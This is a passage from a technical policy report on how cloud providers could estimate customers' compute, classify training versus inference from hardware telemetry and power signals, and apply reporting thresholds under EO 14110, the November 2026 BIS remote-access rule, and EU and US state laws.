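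A provider can start with the hardware configuration, meaning the type and number of chips and the network connecting them. Heim and colleagues wrote that in 2024, a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network made it much more likely that the customer intended large-scale training. The provider knows the configuration before the customer runs anything, whereas the total only builds up during the rental.

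A filter based on configuration alone misses slow runs. If a provider looks only at clusters of 20,000 chips or more, it will miss a customer with 10,000 H100s, who could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months at 35% utilization. The provider therefore also needs the total, or the upper bound from the previous section, to find every customer who had enough compute for a large run.

Filtering first also reduces false flags. Suppose a provider has 4,000 customers who rent accelerators, ten of them are training large models, and its classification method wrongly flags 5% of the customers who aren't. If the provider classifies everyone, it wrongly flags about 200 customers. If it first finds that only 30 customers, including those ten, had enough compute to train a large model, it classifies just those 30 and wrongly flags about one. It also examines detailed readings from only 30 customers' machines.

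### The process from the 2024 paper

Heim and colleagues outline a process in which the provider does most of the work in advance:

1. The provider lists the configurations it offers that could train a leading model at a reasonable cost and speed. Providers tend to specialize in a few types of chip and node, so the list could be short.
2. It runs or simulates different workloads on each configuration, records how the hardware behaves, and labels each recording with the type of workload. Providers with similar hardware could pool their recordings.
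3. It chooses criteria that separate the types of workload and tests them on the recordings. The criteria can be simple limits that an engineer sets by hand, or a classifier, which is a program that learns the differences from labeled examples.
4. When a customer requests or already uses a listed configuration, the provider verifies its identity and asks it to declare what it is running. The provider compares the declaration with the result of automated classification, and investigates further where that result is uncertain.

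The researchers expected large-scale training in 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators, run at a fairly constant rate of operations, produce regular patterns of traffic between the chips, and send little traffic to the internet. Serving a model to users looks different because demand rises and falls and the answers have to leave the cluster. If a customer said it was serving a chatbot from 16,000 chips, but the chips worked at the same rate day and night and sent almost nothing outside the cluster, the provider would have a reason to ask questions.

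These features fit pre-training best. Reinforcement learning looks more like inference, except that the answers stay inside the cluster. A provider with labeled examples of only pre-training and chatbots could easily misclassify reinforcement learning.

### Subtracting what the provider has classified

Once the provider has classified some of a customer's compute as something other than training, it can subtract that compute from the total. The remainder is a new upper bound on the customer's largest training run.

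Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for a year, and counters on the chips record a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 32% of the 16-bit peak. From this total alone, the provider can't rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The provider then classifies 70% of the operations, or 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, as inference. If that classification is right, only 6 × 10^25 FLOP remain, so no training run can have reached 10^26 FLOP.

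To allow for mistakes, the provider can add back the part of the inference label that might be wrong:

Largest possible run = total × (1 − share classified as inference + share classified as inference × error)

With an error of 5%, this gives 2 × 10^26 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The bound depends on which meaning of "5% error" applies.

| Meaning of the 5% error | Largest possible training run (FLOP) |
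|---|---|
| No error | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 5% of all training compute has the inference label | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 5% of the compute labeled inference is training | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| There is a 5% chance that the whole inference label is wrong | 2.0 × 10^26 |

The last case is the dangerous one. If the provider classifies thousands of jobs and its mistakes are independent, its error rate will average out to about 5%. But if the customer ran one very large workload all year, the provider is either right or wrong about all of it. There is then a 95% chance that the bound is 6 × 10^25 and a 5% chance that subtraction gives the provider no information.

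For a run of 10^26 FLOP to be possible, 29% of the compute labeled inference, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to be training. That share would be very high for random labeling errors, but not surprising if the customer was generating answers for reinforcement learning or private synthetic data. Compute for both uses counts as training compute under EU rules. Before subtracting inference from the total, the provider therefore needs to know that the compute labeled inference was used to answer users. Traffic leaving the cluster is some evidence of this.

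The provider also has to subtract the operations used for inference, not the chip-hours. Suppose it knows only that inference used 70% of the chip-hours and that the chips running it had half the utilization of the others. Inference then accounts for only 54% of the operations, which leaves 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold.

Subtraction is less useful when the threshold is far below the total. If the provider labeled all of this customer's compute as inference but 5% of it was actually training, that training would amount to 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU threshold.

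A provider can sometimes shrink the remainder without classifying it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes claims that chips were doing specific other work from claims that they could not have contributed to a large run. If the unexplained 6 × 10^25 FLOP came from two equally busy groups of chips that had no connection to each other or to other clusters, neither group could have trained a model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever it was running.

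### Checking declarations against the total

The provider can also ask the customer to list its workloads and the compute each one used, then compare the sum with its own measurement of the total. If the measured total is much larger, the list is incomplete, some of the customer's figures are too low, or the measurement is too high.

Suppose the customer with a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP declares 1.4 × 10^26 for serving users, 3 × 10^25 for training a model and 2 × 10^25 for experiments. These add up to 1.9 × 10^26, which leaves a gap of 10^25 FLOP. The gap has at least two innocent explanations. One is an error in the measured utilization. An error of 4 percentage points, about the size of the differences in NVIDIA's tests, would change the total by 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the gap. The other is that the customer's figure for training may leave out repeated calculations. If a quarter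 of the operations were repeats, the chips performed 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a run declared as 3 × 10^25, which accounts for the entire gap.

If the customer had also left out its experiments, the remainder would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the measurement error. The provider could then ask which jobs are missing from the list and whether the customer abandoned any runs, though there might well be an innocent explanation.

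This check needs a realistic total rather than a cautiously high one. If the provider used the chips' 16-bit peak for the year as the total, 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, an honest customer would appear to be hiding 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for four runs at the threshold. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in international agreements, where an inspector who deliberately overestimates compute may get a total that an honest operator can't account for.

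They also suggest counting chip-hours, which avoids the problem of utilization because the customer's list includes hours that chips spent waiting for data. The example customer had 175 million chip-hours. If its declared jobs account for 95% of them, 8.8 million hours remain. Even at the H100's 8-bit peak, those hours could have yielded only 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, too few for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. However, the provider has to trust that each declared job needed the hours the customer assigned to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running parts of some workloads to confirm this, which requires access to the customer's code.

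### How accurate classifiers are

The evidence in the 2024 paper came mainly from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system. A public dataset contains readings from the system's nodes for more than 3,000 workloads that used accelerators. Classifiers trained on this data in 2022 reached 95% accuracy across ten AI model architectures. But according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), the labeled examples were all AI training jobs. The 95% therefore seems to measure how well the classifiers distinguished between kinds of training, and it doesn't show that they could separate training from inference.

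Heim and colleagues give three other reasons for caution. The researchers mostly produced the labeled data by running the workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software and datasets than real customers use. They tested few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether providers' data could reliably show that a training run had crossed a compute threshold. In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as ready to use where customers cooperate, but found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power draw. Four studies later that year helped fill this gap.

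*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine standard readings from the built-in sensors on NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Collecting them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with at most eight GPUs working together. Their classifier labelled each 30-second window as training or something else, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

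Training accounted for 97.4% of the windows it flagged. That figure is high partly because training made up about 60% of the runs. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of windows were training, about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

The classifier was at least 99.4% accurate when trained on eight of the GPU types and tested on the ninth, so a provider might not have to collect new examples for every new chip.

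In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

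The method works because inference uses only the forward pass, whereas training also runs a backward pass and updates the weights. The update is especially easy to recognize because the chip mostly moves data during this step and draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp tested models with 4 to 21 billion weights, which fit on one chip.

**Power to a whole facility.** In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular swings in power that a large training run causes. All the chips calculate together and then wait while they share their results, so the building's power draw falls and rises about once a second. Serving users doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests start and finish at different times. The swings in a real run speed up and slow down, for instance when one chip overheats and the rest have to wait for it, so the researchers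 used a method that tracks these changes in timing.

In tests on simulated power readings split into five-minute windows, the method detected at least 96% of the windows with a large training run, with the threshold set so that 1% of the windows without one gave a false alarm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Many existing logs would be useless for this. For example, Google's log records average power every five minutes, which would average out the rhythm completely.

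The result depends on the simulation. The researchers took their model of training from published work based on measurements of real data centers, but they had to build their own model of inference and did not check it against measured power. The method also can't measure the size of a training run. A provider could combine it with the customer's total compute, which limits how large a training run could have been but doesn't show whether there was one.

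*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took an approach closer to checking declarations. Its detector learned the supply current patterns of only the work that an operator had declared (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% of idle windows.

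A monitor that raised an alarm only after several flagged windows caught all 188 periods of training mixed into declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the true rate for a chip serving users could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

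All four studies also tested detectors against operators who try to hide training. Across the studies, detectors caught most attempts, but a few made detection much less reliable. Hiding training often made it slower or less efficient.

None of the four took measurements on a cluster as large as those the filtering step would select. The largest measured job used eight GPUs, and the facility readings were simulated.

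### What an error rate means for a customer

The studies report errors per window, but a regulator would receive reports about customers. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day, or a thousand a year, at a facility that never runs a large training job. A provider can't report each of these.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each window, they calculate p, the share of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that look at least as much like training as it does. They convert p to a factor, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. A typical innocent window has a p of 0.5 and a factor of 0.71, which lowers the product. A window with a p of 0.01 has a factor of 5. The monitor raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which takes at least two windows with an extremely low p. For innocent windows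 the factor averages about 1, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitor runs. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the monitor raised three false alarms.

That guarantee holds only if errors in different windows are independent. Some innocent work has a regular pattern, such as a group of servers that only read prompts or a large batch of evaluations running overnight, and a customer doing it could look suspicious in every window. Observing that customer for longer would make the error look more convincing, because averaging over more windows reduces only random errors.

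Kimpson found systematic errors of this kind. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of their classifier, one of which was also trained on examples of disguised training. On Kimpson's recordings of a chip reading prompts, the version without those examples labeled 2.4% of the windows as training, while the version with them labeled every window as training. Kimpson's own detector also flagged every prompt-reading window when its examples of declared work left out prompt reading. When it was trained on a few minutes of recordings from a single day, it flagged 29% of the windows in which the same chip was generating answers on other days. A customer that changes its software or starts serving a new model could set off false alarms until the provider updates its examples.

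The provider and the regulator may also disagree about when to raise a flag. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability that a window is training, and whoever uses it chooses the threshold for a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for secret training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a provider would set it high to avoid flagging legitimate customers. One way to satisfy both is to set it low but treat a flag only as a reason to question the customer, and to tell the regulator only if the answers don't explain the flag. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself establish a violation. The detector in that study can't support a stronger conclusion anyway, since it was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI.

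A provider can use the total to settle some cases before asking the customer. If a classifier flags a customer for training but the customer's unexplained compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, no training run on that cluster can have reached 10^26 FLOP, so the provider has no run of that size to report even if the flag is correct.

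## Using the total as a reporting threshold

A rule can also require a provider to act when a measure of a customer's compute passes a set level, whatever the customer ran. The provider can check this from its records without classifying the workloads. The measure could be the customer's total operations, but the United States chose a different one for a rule it issued in November 2026.

The consequences of crossing the threshold can also vary. Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping, where the provider stores information about its customers' use, from reporting, where it passes the information to an authority. A rule could also require the provider to check who the customer is, or require someone to apply for a license. An error in the figure can put a company in breach of the law if crossing the threshold triggers a license requirement, but may lead to only a few phone calls if it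 just triggers a report.

### Four possible triggers

Suppose a regulator wants to hear about customers who could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. It could set the threshold in any of four quantities:

- Cumulative operations: more than 10^26 FLOP since the rental began.
- Chip-hours: more than 28 million since the rental began, which is what H100s would need for 10^26 FLOP at their full 16-bit speed.
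- Throughput: a measured rate above 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would give 10^26 FLOP in a year.
- Capacity: chips with a combined rated speed above 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 3,200 H100s.

The table applies these triggers to four customers. The first three run their chips at 40% of the 16-bit peak, and the fourth reserves chips but never runs anything.

| Customer | Operations (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Throughput (FLOP/s) | Capacity (FLOP/s) |
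|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for five years | 4.4 × 10^25 | 31 million (over) | 2.8 × 10^17 | 6.9 × 10^17 |
| 10,000 H100s for one day | 3.4 × 10^23 | 240,000 | 4.0 × 10^18 (over) | 9.9 × 10^18 (over) |
| 20,000 H100s for a year | 2.5 × 10^26 (over) | 175 million (over) | 7.9 × 10^18 (over) | 2.0 × 10^19 (over) |
| 20,000 H100s for a year, idle | 0 | 175 million (over) | 0 | 2.0 × 10^19 (over) |

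Only the third customer performed 10^26 operations, and every trigger catches it. The other three customers show where the triggers differ.

A threshold on cumulative operations is the closest match to the laws on training, which use the same unit. It applies to slow and fast runs alike. However, the provider has to estimate utilization, so a customer near the threshold can dispute the result. The threshold also needs a time period, because otherwise almost any customer who stays long enough will cross it. A customer with 2,000 H100s at 40% utilization passes 10^26 FLOP after about four years, even if it only uses them to answer users' questions. A rolling window, such as the most recent twelve months, avoids this, but the provider then misses any run that takes much longer than a year, so the window has to be at least as long as the longest run the regulator cares about.

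Chip-hours come straight from the invoice, so there is little to dispute. Like cumulative operations, they have to be counted over a set period. A chip-hour threshold also catches customers who reserved hardware and left it idle, which a regulator may or may not want. It treats all chips alike, although at the 16-bit peak, 10^26 FLOP takes 89 million hours on A100s, 28 million on H100s and 12 million on B300s. If the regulator set the limit at 28 million hours, a customer with B300s could perform up to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP before anyone had to report it. A workable rule therefore needs a conversion factor for each type of chip, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

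Throughput gives a much earlier signal, because a large run reaches its normal rate within days. The provider has to average the rate over perhaps a day or a week, so that a busy hour after a product launch doesn't trigger a report. A throughput trigger misses slow runs. At 3.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a customer stays under the limit but still reaches 10^26 FLOP in 386 days. The trigger also depends on hardware readings, which are hard to get when the customer rents bare metal.

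Capacity is the only one of the four that the provider knows before the customer starts work. It requires no measurement or averaging period, only a date on which to count the chips, although a rule could also set a minimum holding period. However, capacity does not account for how long or how hard the chips run. The customer with 10,000 chips for a day is over the limit, even though it performed less than 1% of the operations of the customer with 700 chips for five years.

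If the threshold is a total of operations or chip-hours, the provider reports only after the customer has used the compute. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for customer checks dealt with this by adding warnings at set fractions of the threshold. If a customer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP a month and the threshold is 10^26, warnings at a quarter and a half of the threshold would come after about five weeks and two and a half months. The provider would then have another two and a half months to ask questions before the customer crosses the threshold. The warnings are less useful for the largest developers. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in about 16 hours at full speed, so a warning at the halfway point would have come about eight hours before the threshold.

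### Executive Order 14110 and the proposal for foreign customers

The October 2023 order set reporting thresholds of 10^26 total operations for training runs and 10^20 operations per second of capacity for clusters. A cluster with exactly that capacity would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilization. The order set a lower training threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

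The cluster threshold did not specify a number format. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, but only about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers. A company with 70,000 H100s was therefore above the threshold if it used the 8-bit figure from the data sheet, and below it if it used the 16-bit figure.

A separate part of the order dealt with cloud providers' customers, to whom neither duty applied as such. As Heim and colleagues describe, it directed the government to make American providers identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement this, which would have required providers to report transactions that resulted, or could result, in a foreign customer training a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Commerce would have defined the technical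 conditions for such a model. Until it did, the order's own test was a run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

The proposed duty concerned training, so providers would have needed some idea of what a customer was doing, but they would not have had to keep a running total for every customer. The words "could result" would still have made the available compute relevant. Heim and colleagues wanted to go further and have providers also record and check domestic customers whose compute use reached the level needed for leading models.

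President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not issued a final version of the proposal by then, so American providers never had to follow the reporting rule. The part of the proposal about identifying foreign customers was also based on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and left in place.

### The November 2026 rule

The next American rule on rented compute was an export control rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published it on 19 November 2026. It took effect that day as an interim final rule, which means it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

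The rule addresses a gap in export controls that seemed to let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. An October 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, did not mention computing services. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought large numbers of chips and rented them out. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

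Under the rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The requirement also covers related software and technology.

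Several provisions extend this beyond the original sale:

- **Changes of use.** If a data center bought its chips legally and later begins renting more than the threshold to covered companies, BIS treats this as a new transfer. The data center's owner or operator then needs a license, even though the chips have not moved.
- **Existing customers.** A data center that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), an application alone is not enough.
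- **Customer checks.** The exporter has to find out how the data center screens its customers. If the data center can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead.
- **Notices.** When an exporter sells chips without a license, it has to tell the buyer that renting more than 12 million TPP to covered companies would require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

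BIS decides applications case by case. It can also impose the license requirement on an individual company by writing to it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the usual license exceptions do not apply unless BIS says otherwise, and that a company can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

The one exemption by type of use is for compute that goes exclusively to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. This compute needs no license, but the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

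Another part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however the chips will be used. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Buyers with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt in the five countries if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report gives the TPP and quantity of each product, so BIS can add up the capacity these companies receive, but it would not show how much of that capacity their own customers use.

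The rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturers and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

American export controls already used total processing performance (TPP) to measure individual chips. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Using 8-bit numbers gives almost the same result, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Where formats give different values, the chip's TPP is the highest of them. TPP uses the speed without sparsity, so it avoids that source of confusion as well.

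Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives about 758 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would perform this many operations in a year:

7.5 × 10^17 × 31,536,000 seconds × 0.40 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A customer using 758 H100s for a year at 40% of their 16-bit peak would use about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for a single model. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilization, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25. At the 16-bit rate, the customer would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year.

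This is a small amount of hardware by the standards of earlier rules. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about 130 times as high at 16-bit precision. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new figure "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a license.

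Any sizable Chinese developer is likely to exceed the threshold. MiniMax's disclosed R&D compute spending would buy about 70 million H100-hours in a year, the equivalent of running 8,000 H100s continuously. If MiniMax rented them all from one data center outside China, that data center would exceed the threshold more than tenfold.

The limit applies to capacity, so it is a poor measure of how much compute a customer uses. The customer in the earlier table with 700 H100s has 11.1 million TPP. If it were the data center's only Chinese customer, the data center would need no license under this provision, although the customer would perform 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP over five years. The customer with 10,000 H100s for one day has 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold, but performs only 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

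In export control, a limit on capacity has a practical advantage over a limit on consumption, because an exporter has to decide whether it needs a license before it ships. At that point it may know how many chips the data center plans to rent to Chinese companies, but nobody can know how many operations those companies will perform. BIS would learn that a consumption limit had been breached only after the customer had used the compute.

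### Measurement questions the rule leaves open

The threshold looks exact, but lawyers have found several places where a data center can't tell what to add up.

The most important question is whether to combine customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly settle whether access for separate covered companies counts together. Suppose a data center rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Each has 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million, which is above it. The data center needs a license only if the rule counts the three together. The firm concludes that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers and should document their method. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists both the threshold and the method of aggregation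 among the main points industry should consider commenting on. The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centers, which raises further questions about which chips belong to the same group.

It is also unclear which data centers the 90-day deadline covers. It applies to those that provide a "significant volume of compute power", which the rule doesn't define. Jones Day reads the phrase as anything above 12 million TPP. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably had that figure in mind, but notes that the rule doesn't include it or identify the prohibition from which the license would exempt the data center. On Jones Day's reading, the deadline wouldn't apply to a data center with 10 million TPP rented to Chinese companies, but its operator couldn't be certain.

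Any limit on capacity is hard to apply to on-demand rental. If a covered company may request up to 2,000 H100s but normally uses 500, its access is 32 million TPP based on what it may request and 8 million based on what it normally uses. A provider could avoid this ambiguity by setting a technical cap on what the customer can request.

Because of the recommender exemption, the data center also needs to know what the customer uses the chips for. A company that uses 600 H100s to recommend videos and 200 to train a language model has 12.7 million TPP in total, but only 3.2 million for the work BIS is concerned about. WilmerHale describes the exemption as applying when the data center provides computing power "only" for a recommender, which suggests that mixed use could count in full. Either way, the data center can't tell from a chip count whether the 600 chips run a recommender, so it has to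 rely on the customer's statement or find another way to check.

A second test in the same rule measures a customer's share of a data center's compute. BIS says an older provision already covers chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of the data center's "total compute". Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying the provision "is not, and has never been" limited to direct recipients. BIS therefore regards some past rentals as violations and advises the companies involved to disclose them.

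This test depends on a customer's share of a data center's compute rather than the amount. A company that rents 60 of a small data center's 100 H100s passes 50% with less than 1 million TPP, while one that rents 20,000 of 100,000 H100s stays below 50% with 316 million TPP. The result can also depend on whether "compute" means capacity or use, and BIS uses both "total compute" and "computing capacity". If a Chinese company rents 450 of a data center's 1,000 H100s and runs them at 50% utilization while the other customers average 30%, it has 45% of the capacity but performs 58% of the operations.

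More fundamentally, WilmerHale conclude that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that a company providing computational capacity was not exporting anything to its users, so the service fell outside export controls. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court decided that BIS lacked the authority, the United States would again have no general limit on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad.

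### A proposal to audit cumulative use

Two months before the rule, Avellar and Grunewald proposed audits that would measure consumption instead. If a future condition on chip exports limited how many FLOP a foreign cloud provider could sell to customers outside the United States, the audits would check whether the provider had kept to the limit.

The provider would collect each customer's allocation logs and billing records, plus readings such as utilization or power draw where it has them. It would then estimate the FLOP of each job with the formula described earlier, add up the FLOP for each customer, and check the jobs' total accelerator-hours against the hours it billed. If the jobs account for many fewer hours than the invoices, either some jobs are missing or the customer left chips idle. Twice a year, the provider would send BIS or an accredited auditor a list of customers and the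 total compute each had used, with the underlying records.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium and describe them as relatively invasive. They therefore suggest auditing only customers who use more than a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter, in countries where prohibited uses are more likely. They don't specify the number, but it could be worked out from a training threshold. Performing 10^26 FLOP takes 14 million GPU-hours on H100s running at their 8-bit peak. A customer that uses fewer than 3.5 million GPU-hours every quarter can't reach 10^26 FLOP in a year on H100s, so an auditor concerned with runs of that size could leave that customer out.

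The same limit would exclude many customers that the November rule covers. A company with 758 H100s uses at most 1.7 million chip-hours a quarter. An audit designed around 10^26 FLOP would never include that company, but one more H100 in China's name would put its data center above 12 million TPP.

Half-yearly reports suit an annual limit but give little warning. A customer that starts using 20,000 H100s on 1 January at 40% utilization passes 10^26 FLOP in late May, but the provider would not report it until after the end of June. Avellar and Grunewald consider cumulative compute relevant to training thresholds, and computing power relevant to caps on how much a provider may supply at one time. A regulator could use computing power to decide who needs approval in advance, and cumulative compute to check afterwards how much approved customers used.

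### Laws that apply to developers

The laws that set thresholds in operations make the developer responsible for reporting. In the EU, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of when its model meets the 10^25 FLOP condition or when it becomes known that it will. A developer planning a large run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is over.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Illinois has a law with a compute threshold for developers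 too.

None of these laws requires a compute provider to count its customers' operations. Investigators may ask a provider for records, but the provider doesn't have to produce a total or tell anyone when a customer passes a threshold. The November 2026 rule comes closest to such a requirement, but it makes a data center add up the rated capacity of chips.

A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have gone further. It would have applied to operators of large clusters when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, whatever the customer's purpose. The operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down its work.

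### The dispute over compute as a trigger

The objection to fixed thresholds that matters most in practice is that algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP at first would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model, took relatively little compute to train. Its widely quoted training budget of $6 million would buy 3 million H100-hours at $2 each, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilization. A customer running such a job would be well below both the EU and the American training thresholds.

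A capacity threshold can catch an efficient run that a threshold on cumulative operations misses, but only if the customer is in a hurry. To finish 3 million chip-hours in two months, a customer needs about 2,050 H100s, nearly three times the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. With six months, it could use fewer than 700 H100s and stay below the threshold.

Lawmakers can also lower the threshold. The Commission can change the EU's, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so each reduction brings more companies under the rules, including many that only serve existing models.

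As an alternative, Avellar and Grunewald suggest reviewing customer thresholds periodically or tying them to the amount of compute the world produces each year. Such a threshold would rise over time and keep the list of customers short. It would make sense if the main danger comes from whichever models are most advanced, since their developers also benefit from better algorithms and will probably still use the most compute. It would make little sense if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because the compute needed for that ability falls every year. People who disagree about how to update a threshold often disagree about which of these dangers matters more.

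Critics also object that a law counting only training compute misses part of what makes a system capable, because a model can give better answers if it works on each problem for longer after training. This objection is weaker against a customer's total, which includes inference, and against capacity, which is the same for any use. The November rule covers both training and inference, as BIS describes its target as computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

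The total doesn't show how a customer used its inference compute. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^24 FLOP produces roughly 7 trillion tokens. That could be 7 billion short answers of 1,000 tokens each, typical of a popular chatbot, or 7 million attempts at hard problems with a million tokens each. The provider would report both kinds of customer, and a regulator concerned about long reasoning on dangerous problems would have to find out which kind each one was.

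The broadest criticism is that compute is only loosely related to harm. Avellar and Grunewald partly concede this, noting that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of compute, and that some actors could get enough at home or from smuggled chips. They conclude that checks on use should be one layer of enforcement, not the main defense against the most determined adversaries.

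Supporters answer that compute is a way to decide whom to look at first, and some laws already combine it with other criteria. Executive Order 14110 tried to adjust for risk by setting a lower threshold for biological data. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. Testing what a model can do would be a more direct measure, but it requires a finished model and access to it, which a cloud provider normally doesn't have.

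That answer works better for a training threshold than for a customer's total or capacity. A training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a large model, but a customer with the same total may have trained nothing, so the total alone is only a reason to ask questions. The November rule attaches a much heavier consequence to 758 chips, but only for companies from particular countries. If an American or French company rents the same chips from the same data center, they don't count toward the 12 million unless the company is using them to train or supply models for a covered company.

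## Adding up a customer's use across accounts and providers

Whether a customer exceeds a compute threshold depends on who counts as one customer. A provider that treats two subsidiaries of a company as separate customers gets two smaller totals instead of one combined total. A company that rents from three providers appears in three sets of records, and usually nobody compares them.

### From accounts to customers

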